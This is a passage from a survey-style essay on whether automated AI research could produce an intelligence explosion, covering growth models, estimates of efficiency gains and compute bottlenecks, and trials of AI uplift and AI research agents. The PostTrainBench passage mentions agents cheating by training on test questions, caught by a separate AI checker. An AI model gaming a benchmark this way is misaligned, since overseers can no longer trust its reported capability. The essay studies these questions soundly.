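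Such an equation could arise if A measures the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly with the logarithm of that number, because they gain from having more colleagues. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this form for much the same reason. However, it requires a fairly exact balance, which a small amount of duplication could upset. Faster-than-exponential growth in a measure of AI also need not lead to infinity. For example, a measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would never reach infinity if that pattern continued.

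Ord's more important result concerns the delay between making an improvement and using it for further research. Equations like these assume there is no such delay. In practice, an improvement must first go through a cycle, which for many improvements means training a new model. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

Suppose each trip round the loop doubles A and takes three months. A then rises 16-fold in a year and about a million-fold in five, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to six months, so A reaches infinity at that point. The eleventh doubling would have to take about two hours and the twentieth about 15 seconds, far less time than any present training run takes.

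Larger gains can't make up for a fixed delay. If A started at 2 and every three-month loop squared it, A would pass 65,000 within a year. But it would still be finite after any number of loops, and only finitely many loops fit into any finite period. Ord proves that, when progress comes in such steps, a singularity requires the loops to shorten fast enough that their total time is finite, and the gains to add up to infinity. If the first loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time is infinite, and no gains, however large, produce a singularity. If the loops shorten only slightly faster than that, even small and shrinking gains can produce one.

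The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of the halving schedule in 1985. In Ord's retelling, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, which had been taking two years each time. Each doubling also makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff's model has the shrinking generation time that a singularity requires, but it leaves out β and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

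Ord notes that some self-improvement loops already have very short generation times. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to feed back into the loop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds training time to the standard growth model and finds that a complete explosion within ten months is much more plausible if training runs have already shrunk to a month or less by the time AI does all the research. The analysis leaves out improvements that don't need a new training run, which could make the explosion faster.

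The length of the development cycle also limits how quickly the feedback can build up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a feedback loop with a delay and borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. Here, the number measures how much an improvement boosts later research relative to how fast research is getting harder. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one cycle to the next, as an epidemic does. However much research a company does, these effects can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, they could at most double every six months.

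Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would most likely have several phases. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can fall no further, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. The explosion I. J. Good described would then be real but temporary, and it would not include a singularity. Ord still thinks that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

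### Several loops at once

The substitution L = CA applies only when AI does all the research, but at present people and AI systems share the work. Cunningham and colleagues offer a condition that applies to any mix of the two. They draw the research process as a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, and give each arrow an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

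Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, efficiency affects research directly, mostly because after earlier discoveries, the remaining ones are harder to make. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, which lets it improve algorithms faster.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the speed of improvement by 0.3%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. If human reviewers can't keep up and the 0.3% drops to 0.15%, the core loop falls to 0.3, the total falls to 0.8, and progress fades. Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity can make a loop weak even when the others are high.

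This condition includes the earlier one as the case where AI does all the research. The direct loop then has strength 1 − β and the core loop has strength λ, and these sum to p.

Elasticities can change, so a total above 1 today doesn't guarantee one above 1 next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others, and they show how this could produce growth spurts that stall. For example, training a model might require two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, an overall efficiency gain of 82%. Making it ten times as efficient again cuts the total to 50.5, a further gain of only 9%. The second gain is smaller because the process AI can't improve already accounted for 50 of the 55 units.

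A spurt can also end because little room for improvement is left. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as with code that runs existing models faster, and less with the overall design of a network, where results are harder to check. Early gains from automation could therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

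Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his model, research gets harder as a given approach nears its limit, and the reproduction number eventually drops below 1. A major scientific advance could move the limit and restart the process. He also shows why fast progress is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Buying more chips speeds up both the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas, so a company can progress quickly even with a reproduction number below 1. A company whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may show nothing unusual.

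Other loops run outside the laboratory. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which advances in one help the others and economic growth pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The additional loops can push the total above 1 when software alone falls short. But they are slower because they involve factories, investors and customers, so they do less to support an explosion that takes months.

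Feedback loops can also run between companies. In Burtsev's model, every company can have a reproduction number below 1 while the industry's is above 1, because each company builds on the others' advances. This formalizes Hanson's older point that a team's rivals benefit from its discoveries, and it means that a study of a single company could miss an industry-wide acceleration.

### What the equations leave out

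The Jones equation assumes that a given proportional increase in researchers always produces the same proportional increase in the speed of progress. This assumption is suspicious, though it did little harm while researchers were human. With λ at 0.5, a million researchers make progress about 32 times as fast as a thousand do, and a trillion make it about 32,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this can't be right. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory with today's tools, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to see the result of one attempt before they make the next.

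Trammell proposes that research also depends on "parallelization technology", which lets people or machines divide up work, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves too slowly for an explosion, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

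AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results without years of training, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. He also worries that copies of one model tend to think alike, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. His argument weakens the case for a singularity because an r above 1 no longer establishes that an explosion would happen on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out, and nobody has properly measured the missing quantity.

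The standard model's single number for efficiency also wrongly treats quantity as a perfect substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, so the outcome depends on whichever improves more slowly.

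If only efficiency improves, human work limits the pace of research, which is the bottleneck Thorstad describes. Capability has to keep improving so that the share of tasks only people can do keeps falling, although in Tadepalli's model AI never needs to take over the last one. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows. Tadepalli also notes that the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a model runs, whereas most estimates of r are based on how efficiently it is trained. These two kinds of efficiency can improve at different rates.

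The equations also treat human decisions as fixed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines what happens if a company diverts some of its AI workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. In the example above with β at 0.5, diverting half the workforce would postpone it from 1.8 years to 3.6. Diverting a share that rises with capability can prevent it. To keep growth exponential under the paper's central values, a company would have to divert 47% of its AI workforce once AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% once it was a thousand times as capable. A company in a race would find that difficult, but a singularity in these models does depend on how people choose to use AI.

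Finally, most of these models describe efficiency much more than intelligence. Ord remarks that they show an explosion in the supply of labour. They could therefore underestimate progress, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more. They could also overestimate it. Much recent progress has come from tasks whose answers can be scored cleanly, and even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at other tasks. Efficiency could then soar while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

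The choice of measure matters less for singularities than the disputes about Elo ratings might suggest, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Measures with a natural ceiling are an exception. A model's time horizon would become infinite if the model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Ord thinks such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, so an infinite time horizon would not show that the model was superintelligent.

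Ord concludes that measurement alone cannot settle whether growth ends in a singularity, because the answer depends on the whole future course of the relationship between A and its speed of improvement, and researchers can observe only a short stretch of it. An r above 1 over that stretch is evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is evidence against one, but neither is conclusive without assumptions about the rest. Ord also suggests watching whether the returns are rising or falling, and having the leading companies report how long their training cycles take.

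## Estimates from the history of research productivity and computing power

The longest record of how much progress research effort produces comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with growth across a range of industries, products and firms, and found in every case that effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Thorstad's figure that each doubling of chip density came to need 18 times as many researchers comes from this paper. By the mid-2010s, a workforce the size of that in the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years to achieve a doubling that had once taken two.

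These figures are evidence against the idea that AI research will accelerate easily. Chip-making also has a feedback loop, since better chips help engineers design the next ones, yet its rate of progress held steady only because companies kept hiring more researchers. If AI research behaves the same way, much of the help that AI gives human researchers will go into offsetting the growing difficulty of the work.

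But the figures don't show that a fully automated loop would fade. The research workforce grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort, which would put r for chip density at roughly 5. Chip progress never exploded because denser chips did not add chip researchers. In a fully automated loop, more efficient AI software would add AI researchers. The data are much poorer on whether the returns in AI software are anywhere near as high.

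### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Estimating r for AI requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. The standard figure for efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three.

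Rival estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed, so it measures little besides better methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, compares many such estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gives its own best guess.

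| Source | What it counts | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Better methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Gains in the first stage of training, on text | About 3× |
| Epoch AI | Gains in all stages of training, including better data | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | The least compute that suffices for a given capability | 16× to 60× |

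Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so a few models can greatly change an estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would suggest that efficiency grows more than 200-million-fold a year. The statistical approach of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treats all developers at a given date as having equally good methods, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make their estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

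It is also hard to see where such large gains could have come from. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Much of the gain may have come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran small-scale experiments on data and model designs from 2019 to 2025 and found that improvements in data mattered more than improvements in design. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, developers were training separate programs to predict which pages would make a model better.

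Some of the apparent gain comes from distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. A high rate of catch-up is therefore weaker evidence for a self-improvement loop than it seems, although some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

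### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, used existing estimates of efficiency growth as the output, and found the values of r that fitted both. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it.

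Ho and Whitfill also describe a way to estimate r without counting papers, using OpenAI's growth from late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. They weight compute at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

In this version, r would be about 2 with Epoch AI's tenfold rate of efficiency growth, but about 0.4 with Gundlach's 1.6. That difference alone is enough to change whether a fully automated loop accelerates or fades.

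Research effort is also hard to measure, because fields and companies use ideas developed elsewhere. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and this technique owes much to computer vision. Counting language papers misses such contributions, and counting OpenAI's staff misses what its researchers learned from academics. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this makes their estimates of r too low. Academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort behind the same progress.

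Another weakness is that Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Some earlier estimates of this kind even imply that two researchers working at once achieve more than twice as much as one. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either parameter alone, but they describe the uncertainty as very large, with ranges that include values above and below 1. A central estimate above 1 is a reason to take an explosion seriously, but an estimate of 1.2 with this much uncertainty does not establish that the ratio exceeds 1.

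### Whether research would run short of chips

An r above 1 leads to acceleration only if AI labour can substitute for every other input to research. Experiments need chips, and in a software-only explosion the number of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and doubling labour alone always raises that effort by about 26%. Acceleration then requires a third of r to exceed 1. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the feedback loop weakens over time.

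That case assumes that labour can replace compute moderately well. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which compares the percentage change in the mix of two inputs with the percentage change in their relative price. Extra labour can make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually caps the speed of research, however many researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill's example uses an elasticity of exactly 1.

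Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies increased their ratio of compute to research labour by a larger percentage than the relative price changed. This gave an elasticity of 2.58. If that is right, a shortage of chips would not stop a software explosion, and the outcome would depend on r.

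Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that bigger models need bigger experiments. They counted how many experiments near the size of the latest training run a company could afford, rather than its raw compute. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, even a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. An explosion would then require each gain in efficiency to make the next so much easier that a fixed human staff could set one off. The record that Bloom and colleagues compiled makes that hard to believe.

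Neither number deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no series on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the near-zero result depends entirely on changes in headcount. The ratio may also be badly wrong, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error would matter little, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was constant. The high estimate is also fragile, because it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

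One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can test ideas at a smaller scale. If an experiment at a thousandth of the scale gives the right answer, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but point out that a one-off gain doesn't change their conclusion. The number of useful experiments has to keep growing on a fixed stock of chips, so AI researchers have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. Chan and colleagues think this plausible, since people can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs. However, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. Even so, better researchers could get more out of their experiments by designing them carefully and skipping those that would fail.

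The height of the cap also matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the economists' formula with an elasticity of about 0.83 and finds that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That rules out a mathematical singularity, but five years of progress would still take only two months. The figure of 30 assumes that compute and labour have equal weight. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the cap falls below eight, and if the elasticity is close to zero, there is hardly any speed-up. So a compute bottleneck could prevent an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, but only if labour is a much worse substitute for chips than an elasticity of 0.83 implies.

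### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Compute could also hold back self-improvement if past gains in efficiency came partly from the growth of training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with other studies' estimates for better data and a few more innovations, the total stayed below 100.

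Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The product is about 3,400, which closes most of the gap to 22,000. Measured in doublings, 88% of the reconstructed gain came from innovations whose value grows with compute.

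On this account, the apparent stream of discoveries was largely two discoveries that became more valuable as developers bought more chips. The measured rate of progress then also depends on the design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. The comparison with the transformer matters far more for a company trying to improve its AI on a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of r that credit researchers with the whole 22,000-fold gain are therefore probably too high.

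It is unclear how much too high the estimate is, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the extrapolation to 2023 spans about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything else introduced after 2023. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

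Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the result may instead arise because developers expected to keep scaling up, and so found algorithms that work best at large scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong incentive to look for improvements that work at its current scale, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If they are right, progress during years of rapidly growing compute is a poor guide to what research with fixed compute could achieve. Epoch AI's Anson Ho doubts that such improvements are easy to find, since nobody has found them yet. He leans towards expecting strong compute bottlenecks, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

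### Data and training time

Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Training on problems with checkable answers already gets around this in mathematics and programming. The method also suits much of AI research, but in biology checking an answer can take months. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data limits would slow an explosion but not stop it. That seems right for AI research, but less certain for skills that a model can learn only from slow or costly feedback. If better data has driven most past progress, future progress depends heavily on whether AI can produce that data itself.

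Long training runs add the delay that Ord's models describe. Higher efficiency would shorten the run needed to reach a given capability, and companies can keep improving an existing model. However, Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on the limits of either approach.

### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to roughly estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the work. They multiplied three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

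The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, following Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They estimate that staff numbers and experimental compute also triple each year, so the return is 1.

They then estimate how efficiency affects capability, which they measure with the ECI. Across existing models, tripling the training compute goes with a rise of about seven points. They assume that tripling efficiency raises the score by the same amount, although the findings of Gundlach and colleagues cast some doubt on that.

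Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With a return of 1, the seven points that come from tripling efficiency would have to be enough to triple research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

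To see how close the actual uplift comes to the threshold, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, it amounts to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold uplift over the whole period.

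At 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is 0.56. A small change to just one of the guesses can change this product a lot.

| Change to the calibration | Strength of the loop (self-sustaining above 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 0.28 |
| Uplift applies only to labour, and labour is a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Efficiency grows 1.6× a year, not 3× | 0.24 |
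| Efficiency grows 10× a year, not 3× | 1.18 |
| The whole uplift came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |

The growth rate of efficiency affects the result most, and can raise or lower it. The fourfold uplift is more likely to be too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very probably an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold uplift would also be closer to the doubled pace that METR later estimated at Anthropic. Corrections to the growth rate and the uplift can offset each other. For example, tenfold growth in efficiency with a twofold uplift gives 0.59, almost exactly the value the calibration started with.

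The bottom row of the table matters because 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point on the index is probably worth more than 9%, and the next may be worth even more. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is below 1 unless efficiency is also growing faster than before.

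The loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, given that the calibration falls short of the threshold even with a generous figure for uplift. But the shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty about efficiency growth alone, so the threshold could be close. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also propose an easier step, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

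## Experiments on how well AI does AI research

Uplift was the weakest input to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who had to rely on a staff survey for it. Experiments can measure it better. People can do the same kind of work with and without AI, or an AI can work on a research problem alone while experts grade the result. The second design is more relevant to self-improvement, because a fully automated loop needs AI that can do research without people.

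### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known trial, now dated, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix or features to add. For each of 246 jobs, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

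Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed submissions, which AI can inflate without getting more done. Here the programmers described each job before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so AI could look useful only by saving time. Jobs took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

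The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The programmers were using early-2025 tools on huge projects they knew extremely well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models. The misjudgement is more worrying, because so much of the evidence on uplift consists of people's estimates of their own speed. METR's staff, who know about this misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of any group in a survey that METR (2026) published in May.

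A follow-up trial with newer tools began in August 2025. It included 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
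| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so at face value the new data don't establish any speed-up. METR thinks there probably was one, and that the estimates are likely a lower bound, because the trial was losing the people and jobs that benefit most from AI. More programmers now refused to do half their work without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

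Leaving out the few jobs where AI helps most can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Across all ten jobs, AI saves 26% of the programmer's time. If the programmer keeps those two jobs out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

Other problems are harder to correct for. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also chose different tasks because AI was good at them, so the time saved may overstate the value gained. METR is considering running shorter, better-paid trials or going back to giving everyone the same tasks.

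Even a flawless trial of this kind would measure only ordinary programming. Research at an AI company also involves choosing what to test, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results.

### Research problems with a clear score

Benchmarks can measure AI research ability more directly by having an agent, an AI that can run programs and act on the results, do the research itself. RE-Bench, an early example, consists of seven problems in machine-learning engineering. According to *Buildrix* (2026), 61 experts provided the human comparison, working for eight hours each. A program scores every solution, and a common scale allows people and agents to be compared under the same time limits.

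OpenAI runs several newer tests on its own models. One of them, NanoGPT, shows how the scoring works. The agent receives a single chip and a program that trains a small language model to a set level of quality. It then has to rewrite the program so that training reaches that level sooner. If the original program takes time *t₀* and the agent's version takes time *t*, then:

score = (*t₀* − *t*) ÷ *t₀*

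A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% would mean training a model in no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original program. Near the top of the scale, an agent could make a large advance and gain few points. Doubling the speed of the best human solution, for example, would raise the score only to about 86%.

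Another test, PostTrainBench Lite, gives the agent five hours to train a raw language model to do well at a task such as mathematics or coding. The score is 0 if the model does not improve and 1 if it matches the original developers' finished version. A separate AI checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a 0 to any agent that cheats.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did well at speeding up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. It also beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at NanoGPT, a test that involves training a tiny model. OpenAI cautions that success with a tiny model does not show an ability to design and run training for frontier models.

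Debugging was harder for Astra. OpenAI tested it on 41 real bugs from the company's own research, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. This is below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability for self-improvement. "High" is one step below "Critical" on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities.

That shortfall was soon out of date as a guide to OpenAI's best model. Less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, remained below that level. The rating is OpenAI's overall judgement of its own product, but it means that the September debugging score is no longer a sufficient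 basis for an argument against rapid self-improvement.

In all these tasks, unlike in much research, someone has already decided what counts as success. Training time can be measured, and a bug that a researcher has already fixed has a known solution. Developers can also use such scores in training, by rewarding a model for whatever raises them. AI is therefore likely to improve faster at benchmarks than at research, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success on benchmarks may not carry over into real productivity.

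### Research questions without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a test that has no automatic score. The researchers chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so an AI agent could not look up the findings. They gave the agent each paper's central question and asked it to write its own paper. People who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's work as they would grade a conference submission.

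One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is being given data unlike what it was built for. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source program OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, a budget for chips, and full internet access.

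The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject".

Engineering did not hold the agents back. Without human help, they reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled what the human researchers had tried first.

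The agents did poorly when those ideas ran into trouble. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six ways to build a detector, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on small tests, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their money for running the model unspent.

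The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. In fifteen rounds, their built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents should have started again, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

This could be the most important detail in the study. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research more reliably than AI agents can avoid producing it, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as a score for training agents on open-ended research, much as they now train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

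The researchers repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether OpenClaw or the original model had caused the earlier failures. Most of them recurred. This time the agent found a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

The study covered only two research questions, which is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit something and could not report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These limitations don't seem enough to explain why graders placed the papers at the bottom of the scale, especially as the AI reviewers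 also rated them poorly. But the study did not test the strongest models of the time. Kirgis and colleagues left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research. The study is good evidence about what agents could do unaided in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about what they will be able to do in 2027.

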